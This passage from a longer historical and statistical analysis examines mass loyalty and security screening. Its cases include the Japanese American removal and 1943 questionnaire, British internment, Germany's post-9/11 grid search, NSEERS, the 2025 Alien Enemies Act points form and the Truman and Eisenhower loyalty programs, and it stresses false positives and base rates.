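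A writer in the magazine Chronicles contends that the cables show widespread espionage by Japanese immigrants and Japanese Americans along the coast. The writer also fairly criticizes the commission for not mentioning MAGIC in its original report. The commission addressed the cables only in an addendum, after Lowman complained publicly.

The historian Greg Robinson replied in *The McCloy Memo* (2005) by citing a postscript that John McCloy wrote by hand on a July 1942 memorandum. McCloy was the assistant secretary of war whom Malkin and her allies credit with the decision. He wrote that most of the people in the camps were under no suspicion, and that the Army had moved them largely because "we felt we could not control our own white citizens in California."

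Robinson thinks the postscript destroys the national security argument, which is a little strong. As he acknowledges, other evidence shows that War Department leaders did fear subversion in early 1942, and McCloy went on defending the removal as a security measure, even manipulating evidence put before the Supreme Court. The postscript is good evidence about motive, but it doesn't show how many spies there were.

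The cables would not justify the removal even if Lowman and Malkin read them correctly. They record what consuls told superiors who had asked for recruits, so the consuls had reason to exaggerate. Even if the cables had proved that 100 residents were spying, the Army would have removed 1,200 people for every spy. The need for secrecy adds little to the argument, because Roosevelt's order let the Army exclude anyone from the coast without a trial. The Army could have excluded named suspects without disclosing its reasons.

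### Britain's tribunals and the Arandora Star

Britain began more carefully, setting up about 120 tribunals in the fall of 1939 to interview German and Austrian residents one by one. None of these residents were British citizens, and most were refugees, many of them Jewish. A lawyer usually presided, and the person being interviewed could bring a friend but not a solicitor. The tribunals placed each person in class A (interned immediately), class B (restricted in travel and possessions) or class C (left free).

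The tribunals heard about 73,000 cases by early 1940. They put fewer than 600 people in class A and some 6,700 in class B, which left about 66,000, or nine in ten, in class C. Tribunals differed in how they used class B, so a person's classification could depend on where they lived. Still, the process distinguished between members of the same group, which an ancestry criterion cannot do.

The government abandoned those distinctions when Germany overran the Netherlands and Belgium in May 1940. Newspapers blamed the defeats on a fifth column, meaning hidden helpers of the invader, and a British diplomat back from The Hague warned that German and Austrian maids could be enemy agents. Police first interned men living near the coast, whatever their class, then people in class B, and from late June men in class C. Officials had become more alarmed, but the tribunals had learned nothing new about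 these people. Those whom a tribunal had cleared were easy to find because it had recorded their addresses.

Britain held no tribunals for Italians. When Italy declared war on June 10, 1940, the police rounded up Italian men using a list of supposedly dangerous Fascists from MI5, the domestic security service. MI5 had relied heavily on membership of Fascist clubs in Britain, but many Italians had joined these clubs to socialize or get help from the consulate, so membership was a poor sign of willingness to fight for Mussolini.

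The government put some of the men it considered most dangerous on the liner *Arandora Star*, bound for Canada. A German submarine sank the ship on July 2, killing more than 800 people, including over 400 Italian internees. Officials at first described the passengers as Nazis and Fascists. Relatives and members of Parliament then asked about individuals. One of the dead was Decio Anzani, a well-known anti-Fascist who had lived in Britain for three decades. An official inquiry by Lord Snell confirmed that the men selected included some who sympathized with Britain.

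The sinking helped turn opinion against internment, and the government released most of the internees over the following year or so. The errors were discovered because the disaster led people to examine the list. If the ship had reached Canada, Anzani would probably have stayed listed as a dangerous Fascist for much longer.

### Germany's search for sleepers

Several of the September 11 hijackers had been students in Hamburg, where they attracted little notice. German police feared that other "sleepers," terrorists living quietly until called on, were still in the country. Eight days after the attacks, Berlin and Hamburg authorized a *Rasterfahndung*, or grid search, in which computers compare large databases to find everyone who fits a profile. The other German states followed.

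The police based the profile on what they knew about the Hamburg group. It covered men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, Muslim, legally resident in Germany, and born in or nationals of one of 26 mostly Muslim countries. Stateless men and men of unknown nationality also qualified. The states took data from universities, residents' registers and the national register of foreigners. The initial data included German citizens, but the police were supposed to pass a man on only if he appeared in all three sources, so the people flagged should have been overwhelmingly non-citizens.

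Kant, in *Nothing doing?*, reconstructed the search from a classified evaluation by the Federal Criminal Police Office.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| People whose data the police collected | About 8.3 million |
| Records in the "sleeper" database | 31,988 |
| Raw matches with other databases | 101,314 |
| Identities left after checks by hand | 3,450 |
| Entries marked as possible suspects | 1,926 |
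| People individually examined, after removal of duplicates | 1,689 |
| Sleepers identified | 0 |

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* (2006) confirms that the search had not identified a single sleeper, let alone led to charges. A Moroccan student brought the case in North Rhine-Westphalia, where the police had collected about 5.2 million records and kept 11,004. The court ruled in his favor, holding that a general threat of terrorism did not justify such a search.

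The profile was so vague that it fit a large number of ordinary foreign students, and the police could not apply it as written. Residents' registers recorded religion only as Catholic, Protestant or "other," so the police used "other" as a proxy for Muslim, a category that would also have included atheists and Hindus. The rule that a student had to live in the state supplying the data failed because many students lived in one state and studied in another. Some states ignored the profile and sent unsorted data, which federal officers had to sort largely by hand. North Rhine-Westphalia supplied more than five times as many records as Bavaria, though its population is only about one and a half times as large.

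To shorten the list, the police looked for men who also had access to something dangerous. They gathered 96 more datasets with about 4 million entries on people including pilots, flight-simulator users, airport workers and employees of chemical companies. A match required the same date of birth and at least two parts of a name in common, but some databases had no dates of birth and others spelled the same person's name differently. Strict matching fails on such data because a man called Mohammed in one file and Muhamad in another looks like two people, while looser matching links strangers who have common names. The computer produced more than three matches for every record in the sleeper database, and officers had to discard most of them.

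Many of the remaining matches were meaningless. Of the 1,926 marked entries, 825 came from the Goethe Institutes, which teach German and issue language certificates that foreign students often need for university, so the police had compared one list of foreign students with another. Another 744 came from police databases, almost all from records created after September 11. Kant does not explain why those records existed, but some may have come from increased police attention to Muslims after the attacks, in which case the search counted the same suspicion twice.

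The search found no sleepers among the 1,689 people. When none of n cases is positive, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the true rate at about 3/n, which here is roughly 0.2 percent. So even if the examinations were good enough to recognize a sleeper, a similar search would probably produce at most about one correct flag in 560. The result is much weaker evidence of how many sleepers the search missed, since a sleeper who had never been a student would not have met the profile.

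The police summoned some of the men they flagged, watched their social circles and questioned their employers. North Rhine-Westphalia alone assigned nearly 400 officers to the operation and related inquiries. Officials argued that the pressure had unsettled extremist groups. That is possible, but they offered no way to measure it and could have made the same claim about any large police operation. After the search failed, the federal police's evaluation recommended standardized records and unique identifiers, such as biometric data, to make the next search run more smoothly. Better identifiers would have removed many false matches, but they would not have made traits such as being a student from Morocco any better at predicting terrorism.

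### American sweeps by nationality

Under the National Security Entry-Exit Registration System (NSEERS), which began in September 2002, the US government fingerprinted and questioned certain visitors at the border. It also ordered men and boys aged 16 and over from 25 mostly Muslim countries to report to immigration offices if they were already in the United States on temporary visas.

About 83,000 men registered inside the country, and the government began deportation proceedings against more than 13,000 of them. Most had overstayed a visa or broken some other immigration rule. Officials said in 2003 that 11 people among those registered or screened at the border had links to terrorism, but the program produced no known terrorism conviction. It was a weak way to search for terrorists because a man planning an attack could stay away. The people most likely to register were those who wanted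 to obey the law, including some whose applications for permanent residence were still pending. The government suspended the main reporting requirements in 2003, removed every country from the list in 2011 and abolished the rules in 2016.

The Iranians arrested in June 2025 were also non-citizens. The arrests took place during a twelve-day war in which Israel and then the United States bombed Iran. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) announced that it had arrested 11 Iranian nationals in 48 hours (CBS News, *ICE arrests 11 Iranian nationals in 48 hours*, 2025). Officials said one was a former member of the Revolutionary Guard, an elite branch of Iran's armed forces, and had admitted connections to the militant group Hezbollah. Another was on a terrorist watchlist, and a third was carrying an Iranian army identity card. Five had criminal convictions.

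Officials did not link any of the 11 to a specific plot, and the Department of Homeland Security said it knew of no current, credible threat to the country. The identity card is weak evidence on its own, because Iran conscripts young men and many Iranian men with no connection to espionage have served in the military. The claim about Hezbollah would be much more serious if proved, but it was an allegation by the agency that made the arrest.

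The 11 men were a small and presumably favorable sample. ICE arrested 220 Iranians that June and 80 in July, compared with 68 in the whole previous fiscal year. The June and July figures come from government data that the National Iranian American Council, an advocacy group, obtained through a lawsuit. Truthout reported them in *FOIA Request Reveals Major Spike in ICE Arrests of Iranians* (2026).

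The general rise in immigration arrests explains only a small part of the increase in arrests of Iranians. ICE made about 113,000 arrests in the previous fiscal year, or about 310 a day. In June 2025 the daily average was 1,200, according to CBS News, roughly four times as many. Arrests of Iranians rose nearly fortyfold, from fewer than 6 a month to 220.

The council's policy director, Ryan Costello, thinks it highly likely that somebody ordered agents to single out Iranians. He said many of those arrested had only a minor complication in their immigration status. Emails released later show that officials treated Iranians as a separate group when planning deportations, but no instruction to arrest people by nationality has become public. *ICE and Iran worked together to deport Iranians from U.S* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the acting head of ICE called the return of Iranians a "priority"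 during the war, and that another official described it as a White House priority. The emails mention 58 Iranians in custody with final deportation orders.

The same emails cast doubt on whether the operation was a defense against Iranian agents. The United States sent more than 100 people to Iran on three flights between September 2025 and January 2026, and ICE officials added names to the passenger lists at the Iranian embassy's request. The deportees included asylum seekers. Eleven detainees said in sworn statements that ICE had forced them to meet Iranian officials, who knew details of their asylum claims. The Department of Homeland Security denies sharing asylum records. If the detainees are right, the government selected people for their connection to Iran and then exposed some of them to the state they had fled.

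## Loyalty questionnaires and point scores

Screening by ancestry treats everyone in a group alike. In 1943 the U.S. government tried to separate the loyal from the disloyal among the people of Japanese descent it had removed from the West Coast a year earlier, relying heavily on a questionnaire. Officials converted the answers into points and then into color-coded groups. In 2025 the government also used points to decide which Venezuelan non-citizens belonged to a gang.

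### The 1943 questionnaire

The form was meant to help the Army recruit volunteers and to help the War Relocation Authority (WRA), the civilian agency that ran the camps, let people leave. Early in the war, the War Department had told draft boards to stop inducting Japanese Americans, according to the National Park Service's *Historic Resource Study/Special History Study*. By the fall of 1942, Army recruiters reported that many Nisei, the American-born children of Japanese immigrants, were bitter about being barred from service. The Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians found that John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, had begun to doubt that the government could hold people in "pens" forever.

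In February 1943 officials began giving the questionnaire to everyone aged 17 or older in the camps, both citizens and non-citizens. The version for male citizens had 28 questions. Most asked for facts, such as relatives in Japan, schooling, foreign travel, languages, religion, clubs, sports and reading habits, but the last two asked for commitments.

Question 27 asked male citizens whether they would serve in combat wherever the Army sent them. Question 28 asked them to swear unqualified allegiance to the United States and to forswear any allegiance to the Japanese emperor. Nisei who had never sworn loyalty to the emperor worried that answering "yes" would look like admitting they once had, and that answering "no" would look like disloyalty to the United States.

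The problem was worse for immigrants from Japan, because American law barred them from becoming citizens and giving up their allegiance to Japan might leave them stateless. Officials eventually rewrote question 28 for them, asking only for a promise to obey the law and not interfere with the war effort. The form for women and immigrants was also titled "Application for Leave Clearance," and some people feared that filling it in would force them out of the camps with nowhere to live.

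People therefore answered "no" for many reasons besides loyalty to Japan. Some were angry about their detention, and others wanted to keep their families together or feared the draft. According to the Association for Asian Studies, officials usually ignored written explanations and treated a qualified answer as a "no." A man who wrote that he would fight once the government freed his parents would have counted as refusing.

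About 75,000 people filled in the form. Some 6,700 answered "no" to question 28 and nearly 2,000 gave qualified answers. The WRA called the results of its loyalty programs "unquestionably beneficial," but the National Park Service doubts this because of the turmoil the programs caused in the camps.

### How the Joint Board scored people

The War Department created the Japanese American Joint Board in early 1943 to combine the agencies' judgments. The board assessed only American citizens, and it did so from written records, without meeting them.

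1. Staff took the facts from each person's questionnaire and checked the name against intelligence files.
2. They scored or sorted the case by a fixed rule.
3. The board made a favorable or adverse finding on whether the person should leave camp. It also considered whether people could work in war plants.
4. The WRA decided whether to let the person go. It did not have to follow the board, and it released some people the board had advised against.

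Calvert Dedrick, a statistician from the Census Bureau, designed the first rule. It added points for signs of American life, such as being Christian or playing an American sport, and subtracted points for signs of Japanese life, such as being Buddhist or practicing a Japanese sport. The scholar Duncan Williams told Religion & Politics that Christians gained two points, Buddhists lost one, and followers of Shinto were automatically refused clearance.

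The board stopped using point scores after about a month and began matching patterns of answers instead. Staff put people with a reassuring combination of answers in a white group and people with a damaging one in a black group. Those in between went into a brown group for closer review.

Two invented people show how much the choice of rule could matter. Only the points for religion are historical; the other point values and the pattern rule are made up. A person needs a total above zero to pass. The pattern rule puts anyone who does not answer question 28 with a plain "yes" in the black group, and anyone else with two Japanese cultural ties in the brown group.

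| | Frank | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Methodist (+2) | Buddhist (−1) |
| Sport | Baseball (+1) | Judo (−1) |
| Question 28 | "Yes, if my parents go free" (−2) | "Yes" (+1) |
| Total points | +1, passes | −1, fails |
| Pattern rule | Black | Brown |

Frank passes under the points rule because the points for his church and baseball outweigh his answer to question 28. Under the pattern rule he does worse than Tom, who gets a second look when Frank does not. Both men, and what the officials know about them, are the same under either rule.

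Both rules mostly measured how American a person's habits seemed. More than half of the people in the camps were Buddhists, so even if every Japanese agent had been a Buddhist, Buddhism would have been less than twice as common among agents as among everyone else in the camps. A likelihood ratio below 2 is very weak evidence when agents are rare. Sports and church membership are also easy for a real agent to fake.

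### What 12,404 adverse findings can show

The board made adverse findings in 12,404 of 38,449 cases, or 32 percent. It cannot have relied on question 28 alone, because all the camps together produced fewer than 9,000 "no" or qualified answers to it. *How the American government judged citizens' loyalty during wartime*, a publisher's summary from UNC Press, puts the share of judged citizens whom officials declared disloyal lower, at one in four, presumably because it counts a different set of decisions.

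The 32 percent is the share of people flagged. The error rate can't be calculated, because nobody has ever known which of the 38,449 people were disloyal. Even someone who left camp and lived quietly might have hoped for a Japanese victory.

If the target is willingness to act for Japan, the board's error rates can be bounded. Suppose that 3 percent of the people it judged, or about 1,150, might have served as saboteurs or agents, the share that Kenneth Ringle of naval intelligence had estimated. Even if the board caught all of them, more than 11,000 of its adverse findings would have been wrong. Its precision would have been at most 9 percent and its false positive rate at least 30 percent. Both figures favor the board, because the commission found no documented spies or saboteurs.

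### Four agencies, one population

Reliability is easier to measure than accuracy because it requires only two judgments of the same person. The Joint Board was one of four bodies judging Japanese Americans. The WRA decided who could leave the camps. The Provost Marshal General's Office, which handled military policing and industrial security, dealt with who could work in war plants. The Western Defense Command, the Army's West Coast headquarters, dealt with who could return to the West Coast.

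The legal historian Eric Muller explains in *American Inquisition* that the Joint Board never managed to coordinate these agencies because their missions were so different. Each agency's decisions often reflected what it wanted, according to the book's publisher, UNC Press. The WRA wanted to empty the camps. General John DeWitt of the Western Defense Command had reason to resist any finding of loyalty because, as the National Park Service points out, the government could hardly claim that a citizen it had certified as loyal was too dangerous to go home.

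If two agencies answer the same yes-or-no question about a person and disagree, one of them must be wrong. Their error rates therefore add up to at least the share of people they disagree about:

error rate of agency A + error rate of agency B ≥ rate of disagreement

Suppose one agency rejects 320 of 1,000 people and another rejects 120 of the same 1,000. They must disagree about at least 200 people, so they make at least 200 errors between them. This holds even though nobody knows which people are loyal.

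Some of the disagreement arose because the agencies were answering different questions. A person might be safe to release to Chicago and still be a poor choice for a job in an aircraft factory. But if the agencies differed only in how strictly they judged the same risk, everyone rejected under the loosest standard would also have failed the strictest. Cases where two agencies each cleared people the other had rejected would show that they were not measuring the same thing.

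Agreement between agencies is weaker evidence that their judgments were correct than it appears. Two agencies that each rejected 32 percent of people at random would still agree in 56 percent of cases, because both would clear most people. The four bodies also drew on many of the same questionnaires and intelligence files, so an error in a file could lead all of them to the same wrong judgment. Japanese Americans challenged only one of these loyalty systems in court, the Western Defense Command's, in a case brought by the dentist George Ochikubo.

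### The points form of 2025

On March 14, 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that allows the government to remove citizens of a hostile nation during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion." His proclamation covered Venezuelans aged 14 or older who belonged to the gang Tren de Aragua and were neither U.S. citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

Officers decided who belonged to the gang by filling in a form attached to the Justice Department's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025). The form lists 20 kinds of evidence.

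| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction or civil penalty for activity related to the gang | 10 |
| Telling an officer of membership or association, even unwittingly | 10 |
| Phone calls with known members about gang business | 10 |
| Taking part in crime with other members | 6 |
| Messages with known members, or a phone holding several members' details | 6 |
| Police or intelligence report naming the person as a member | 4 |
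| Tattoo denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia, drawings or dress indicating allegiance | 4 |
| Living with known members | 2 |
| Group photo with two or more known members | 2 |

A score of 8 or more made the person a validated member. The officer could still validate a person with 6 or 7 points after consulting a supervisor and the immigration agency's lawyers. At least one category had to be based on conduct or information from the past five years.

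A tattoo and a piece of clothing were enough to reach 8 points. As a safeguard, the officer had to consult the supervisor and lawyers first if all the points came from symbols and associations. But a single point-scoring item from another category removed that requirement. An officer who counted a tattoo and a police report naming the person as a member would also reach 8, even if the police had based their report on the tattoo. One tattoo could score several times, as a tattoo, as insignia, and as a symbol in a social media post.

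The form doesn't name specific tattoos. Popular Information's *Trump claims a Michael Jordan tattoo* reported that government material from the court case treated Jordan's "Jumpman" logo and "high-end urban street wear" as signs of gang membership. Both are common among young men with no gang ties, so the likelihood ratio for each is probably close to 1.

Many of the items depend on contact with "known members," but the guidance does not specify how officers identify them. If a validated person counts as a known member, one mistaken validation adds points to the scores of that person's roommates and friends.

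Dedrick's rule included points in a person's favor, but nothing on the 2025 form lowers a score. A steady job, a clean record or a credible denial could therefore help only if an official chose to consider it. The longer officers investigated, the higher a score could go. A score of 5 or lower did not clear someone either, because the form states that a low score is "not a finding" that a person is not an alien enemy.

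The guidance does not explain where the point values came from or report any test of them. A supervisor had to approve each validation, but saw the first officer's conclusion before doing so. An easy way to check reliability would have been to have two officers score the same file separately.

### The men sent to El Salvador

On March 15, 2025, the government flew more than 200 Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, a little over half of them under the Act. The CBS program *60 Minutes* searched for criminal records and found none for about three-quarters of the men. Most of the records it did find were for nonviolent offenses. This suggests that officials relied on weaker evidence than convictions for most of the men. It does not show that three-quarters of them were wrongly flagged, because a man without a record can still belong to a gang.

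An immigration official, Robert Cerna, told the court that the lack of specific information about each of the men highlighted the risk they posed. In 1942 General DeWitt had likewise treated the absence of sabotage as a sign of danger. In June 2025 James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, wrote that significant evidence indicated many of the prisoners had no connection to the gang. No court has tried the men's cases individually, so it remains unknown what share of the men flagged by the form were gang members.

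Even a correct flag would not have shown allegiance to Venezuela. The proclamation claimed that the Venezuelan government was directing the gang, but according to the law professor Steve Vladeck in *The End of the Alien Enemies*, U.S. intelligence agencies had rejected the factual basis for that claim.

### Where the litigation stands

Under the original guidance, a validated person had no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review. Boasberg ordered a halt to the removals on March 15, but the government did not turn back planes already in the air. On April 7 the Supreme Court lifted his order by five votes to four, ruling that detainees had to file habeas corpus petitions, which ask a court to review a detention, in the district where they were held. It also required the government to give them notice and enough time to file. Four days later the Justice Department amended its guidance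 to allow habeas review, and told officers to have the notice read aloud in a language the person understood. The amended guidance kept the scoring form and its point values.

On April 19 the Supreme Court blocked removals under the Act from northern Texas. In September 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled for the detainees on the use of the Act, holding that the gang's activities were not an invasion or predatory incursion. Two of the three judges, however, found the revised notice adequate. The full court soon vacated the panel's decision, and on August 13, 2026, it dismissed the appeal as moot. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) explained in *W.M.M. v. Trump* that the government had by then removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. Judge James Ho wrote separately that he would have upheld the president's actions.

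Vladeck considers the litigation a practical defeat for the administration because, by every public indication, nobody has been removed under the Act since March 15, 2025. But no binding appellate ruling prevents this president or a later one from using the proclamation again. The higher courts addressed presidential power and notice, but did not settle whether a score of 8 points is good evidence of gang membership.

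Two disputes over the first flights were still open in the fall of 2026. The first was over Boasberg's February order that the government arrange and pay for some of the deported men to return. Kunzelman (2026), in *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported*, reports that an appeals panel in Washington seemed divided when it heard the government's challenge on September 25, and that two of the judges appeared skeptical that the men had a right to come back. The second was whether officials committed contempt of court by letting the planes fly on. Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argues that senior Justice Department officials plotted to disable judicial review and that an appeals panel wrongly condoned it.

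## Screening by membership: the American loyalty programs

After the Second World War, the U.S. government began screening its employees, nearly all of them citizens, for Communist and other disloyal ties. It relied heavily on a contact criterion, asking which organizations people had joined and whom they knew. President Truman hesitated because he feared for employees' civil liberties, according to the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. But fear of communism was growing, and in November 1946 the Republicans won control of Congress. Truman signed Executive Order 9835 four months later.

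### How Truman's order worked

*Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) sets out the steps that narrowed more than two million people to a few hundred.

1. A name check. Each agency sent the FBI the names of its employees, and the FBI compared them with its files.
2. A full field investigation, if the check turned up anything damaging. Investigators questioned friends, neighbors and colleagues. Truman later acknowledged that derogatory allegations could start an investigation "whether or not true."
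3. A loyalty board of at least three officials from the employee's own agency. An employee facing charges could have a hearing, with a lawyer and witnesses, but the FBI could keep its informants anonymous.
4. An appeal to the head of the agency, and then to a Loyalty Review Board, which could only give advice.

The government checked the names of new applicants against the records of several agencies, but it checked existing employees only against the FBI's fingerprint and subversive files. In 1948 and 1949 the Civil Service Commission also checked 20,000 of these employees against its own investigative records. It reported in the National Security Council's *Security Requirements for Government Employment* (1954) that 40 of them had files that justified a loyalty investigation. At that rate, the first check had missed about 3,500 more among the other 1.77 million employees. This is a rare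 direct measurement of what a screen missed, but it counts damaging files, and nobody knows whether any of them belonged to a spy.

The check also flagged the wrong people. An early count in Time's *Some Were Disloyal* includes 44 employees who only shared a name with a suspect outside the government.

### The Attorney General's list

The order named six kinds of evidence of disloyalty. Five mostly concerned acts, such as spying, leaking documents or advocating revolution. The sixth, which an official could apply by comparing two lists, was membership in, affiliation with or "sympathetic association" with any organization that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive.

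The government had begun judging loyalty by membership before the order. In 1941 the Attorney General told the FBI that membership in the Communist Party, the German-American Bund or any of seven other groups made a person's loyalty questionable, according to a commission foreword published by the Federation of American Scientists. *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961) explains that after 1947 the Attorney General designated groups without notice or a hearing. In 1951 the Supreme Court let the groups challenge their listing, but an employee accused of belonging to one still could not contest it.

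In theory, membership alone did not prove disloyalty. It could be very weak evidence, because from 1938 Communists had deliberately joined liberals and reformers in causes such as ending employment discrimination, and many members of such a group would have joined because they opposed discrimination. *Guilt by Association*, from Today in Civil Liberties History, reports that old memberships counted too, including those in left-wing college groups of the 1930s.

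Congressman Martin Dies had already applied this kind of reasoning, assuming that one Communist in an organization made the other members Communists or sympathizers. During the war he gave the Attorney General the names of 1,121 people he called disloyal, and the government dismissed two of them. Many in Congress saw this as a whitewash, but even if the government had missed ten times as many disloyal people as it dismissed, the list would still have been poor.

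### How a relative's membership counted

The 1947 order used "sympathetic association" only for ties to organizations, but officials also looked at ties to the people in them. In 1950 Dan Kimball, the under secretary of the Navy, told Congress about an employee who had been cleared of disloyalty but often saw his wife's family, who were Communists. The Navy moved him to another part of the country and wanted the power to dismiss him if he refused to go.

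Friends and colleagues could count against a person in the same way. The FBI reported that the economist Isador Lubin had associated with people who had "Communist tendencies" and with suspected spies, according to the New England Historical Society. His acquaintances gave investigators both praise and damaging claims, and the panel could not reach a definite conclusion. Soviet agents had worked in wartime Washington, so many loyal officials must have known one.

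President Eisenhower's 1953 order explicitly covered sympathetic association with a spy, a revolutionary or anyone who advocated overthrowing the government by force. Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse* quotes a hearing at which a board asked a woman whether she would report her brother if he joined one of the suspect organizations. She said she didn't know, but would certainly report him for sabotage. Her agency dismissed her nearly a year after suspending her.

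A rule like this works like one step of contact chaining done by hand, making the screened group much larger and the evidence weaker. If each member of a listed group has ten close relatives and friends in government, each membership puts ten more people under suspicion, even though none of them joined a listed group.

### Three standards, each easier to fail

Under the 1947 order, an agency could remove an employee only if it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the person was disloyal. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman's *Executive Order 10241* lowered the threshold to "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty. A board that thought an employee 20 percent likely to be disloyal would probably have kept that person under the first test, but could easily have found a reasonable doubt under the second.

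John Service, an American diplomat who specialized in China, passed the first test but failed the second. According to Rackow, the State Department cleared him in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949. The Loyalty Review Board then applied the new standard and found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, so the department fired him. The Supreme Court overturned the dismissal in 1957 because the department had broken its own rules.

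The new wording made less difference overall than his case suggests. Snow, the chairman of the State Department's loyalty board, explained in *Report on Loyalty Security Performance* that the board had always used reasonable doubt when deciding whether someone was a security risk. After the change, the board ruled against three employees on loyalty grounds, which it had not done before. But it also reconsidered 28 people whom Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of being Communists or loyal to the party, and cleared 26 of them. Of the 61 department employees McCarthy named, officials eventually found four ineligible for employment.

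*Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) lowered the threshold for dismissal again. Keeping a person in government now had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security." An agency could fire someone for heavy drinking, mental illness or exposure to blackmail, for example, even if it did not doubt their loyalty.

Defense officials had made a sound argument for part of this standard when they told Congress that a careless employee with access to secrets could do as much damage as a disloyal one. But Eisenhower applied the standard to every agency, and his officials were soon unsure whether a kitchen helper in a veterans' hospital or an animal attendant at the National Zoo could be a security risk. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited the special dismissal powers to jobs that affected national security.

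The order also required agencies to review every employee who had undergone a full field investigation under Truman, and to judge the case again if officials had not yet applied a comparable security standard. The Justice Department supplied a list of 17,816 people whom the FBI had investigated. Employees who had been cleared therefore remained flagged and could face a stricter test years later on the same facts.

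### Gay employees as security risks

Eisenhower's list of disqualifying behavior included "sexual perversion," which officials understood to cover homosexuality. Agencies reported that 207 of the people who left in the program's first seven months had such information in their files. Over the following twenty years, agencies investigated and fired many thousands of gay and bisexual employees because of the order, according to OutHistory's *President Eisenhower issues Executive Order 10450*.

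The official argument for dismissing gay employees was that a foreign government could blackmail them. A Senate committee under Clyde Hoey made this case in 1950, but its one example of a gay man blackmailed into spying was an Austrian officer before the First World War. The policy also made blackmail easier, because exposure now meant losing one's job. None of these dismissals required any sign of attachment to another country.

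### What happened to the people checked

The first and third columns below come mostly from the Civil Service Commission's report, and the second from Snow. The early count of people checked is the Attorney General's, as reported in Time.

| Stage | Truman's program, 1947–1953 | State Department board, 1947–1952 | Eisenhower's program, May–December 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People checked | More than 2.1 million in an early count | No figure | 159,856 routine checks |
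| Cases for investigation or review | 26,236 | 745 | 1,615 that the Commission sent to the FBI |
| Hearings on charges | No total | 97 | 33 that ended in removal |
| Resigned or withdrew | 6,828 | 51 | 1,400 |
| Removed | 560, including rejected applicants | 30 adverse decisions | 1,086, excluding rejected applicants |
| Spies found | None by 1950 | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Seth Richardson, the chairman of the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate committee in 1950 that the program had not uncovered a single case of espionage.

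In Truman's program, twelve times as many people resigned or withdrew as were removed. Some may have been agents who expected to be removed. Others may have wanted to avoid a humiliating hearing or found another job, so these departures cannot be counted as correct flags or as false positives. Of the remaining 18,279 people, the Army handled the cases of 569, and the rest had been cleared or were still waiting for a decision when the program ended.

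Other totals cover different periods and people. In April 1951 the Loyalty Review Board counted 308 dismissals and 3,103 resignations by people under investigation, according to The Press' *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951). For both presidents' programs together, the Truman Library cites an estimate of 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations among more than five million workers from 1947 to 1956. Agencies also rejected applicants for security reasons. They turned down 7,483 in the last three months of 1953, far more than the number of employees they removed.

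The Eisenhower administration's totals caused a scandal that reporters called the "numbers game." The White House announced 1,456 departures in October 1953 and more than 2,200 in January 1954, and the Civil Service Commission announced 6,926 in October 1954. Leading Republicans talked as if these people were disloyal. But of the 2,486 who had been removed or resigned by the end of 1953, only 429, or 17 percent, had files containing information about subversion. Rackow gives 2,727 instead of 2,486, apparently by adding overlapping categories.

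Government agencies disagreed about how many employees they had flagged. The State Department reported 590 security risks, 11 of them subversive, while the Commission's figures for the same department were 117 and 43. The Air Force's chief security officer said he would bet that as many as 95 percent of his service's cases were ordinary dismissals for unsuitability. Congress found that agencies had removed only 342 employees as security risks, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Eisenhower Administration* (1956). A later official count of 8,008 departures included 5,912 that were unrelated to loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*. The administration had promised to be tougher than Truman, so it had a motive to report high numbers.

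### The agents who did hold government posts

Soviet agents did work in the government. In February 1943 the U.S. Army began a secret program, later named Venona, to examine encrypted Soviet diplomatic messages (Benson, *The Venona Story*). Some were messages between Moscow and its intelligence officers. The government released about 2,900 of them in the 1990s.

According to Haynes and Klehr's *Venona* (2017), the decoded messages identify 349 citizens, immigrants and permanent residents who had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence. Codebreakers read only a fraction of the traffic, and defectors and confessions exposed other agents. The NSA's *Venona* has sections on Soviet penetration of military intelligence, the FBI and the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime spy agency.

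Historians who dislike the FBI's methods accept much of this. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The Soviet Espionage Threat*, Athan Theoharis calls the messages conclusive evidence of Soviet espionage. The Soviets learned about the atomic bomb project and about American and British negotiating plans. Truman always insisted that wartime spying had been insignificant, but the CIA (2000) points out that he may never have been told about Venona.

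Being named in a cable does not prove guilt either. Benson (1995) warns in an internal history that some people named in the cables were public figures whose loyalty nobody had questioned, and that others may have been helping the FBI.

Most of these agents were active during the war, so Venona mainly shows the false negatives of earlier vetting. But some were still in place under Truman's program. Judith Coplon, an analyst at the Justice Department, passed FBI material to the Soviets until her arrest in March 1949. William Weisband, who worked for the Army codebreaking agency that ran Venona, told the Soviets about the project.

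### Screening or specific leads

One decoded Venona message pointed the FBI to Coplon, and another led it to a man who named Weisband as his Soviet contact. Elizabeth Bentley, an American courier for Soviet intelligence, exposed many earlier agents when she went to the FBI in 1945 and named dozens of people. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote to the White House about her information that November, sixteen months before Truman's order. Several of the most important suspects had left the government before the name checks began.

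This doesn't prove that mass screening was useless. Loyalty boards were not trying to prove espionage, and the FBI handled its spy cases separately. A name check can also make a good lead more useful by revealing that a person one agency suspects now works for another, though the check's value then comes from the lead.

The rest of the process could probably have achieved little. Even if all 349 people in Venona had still been federal employees in 1947, and the program had investigated every one of them, they would have made up only about one in 75 of the 26,236 cases. Three times as many Soviet agents would still have made up only about one in 25.

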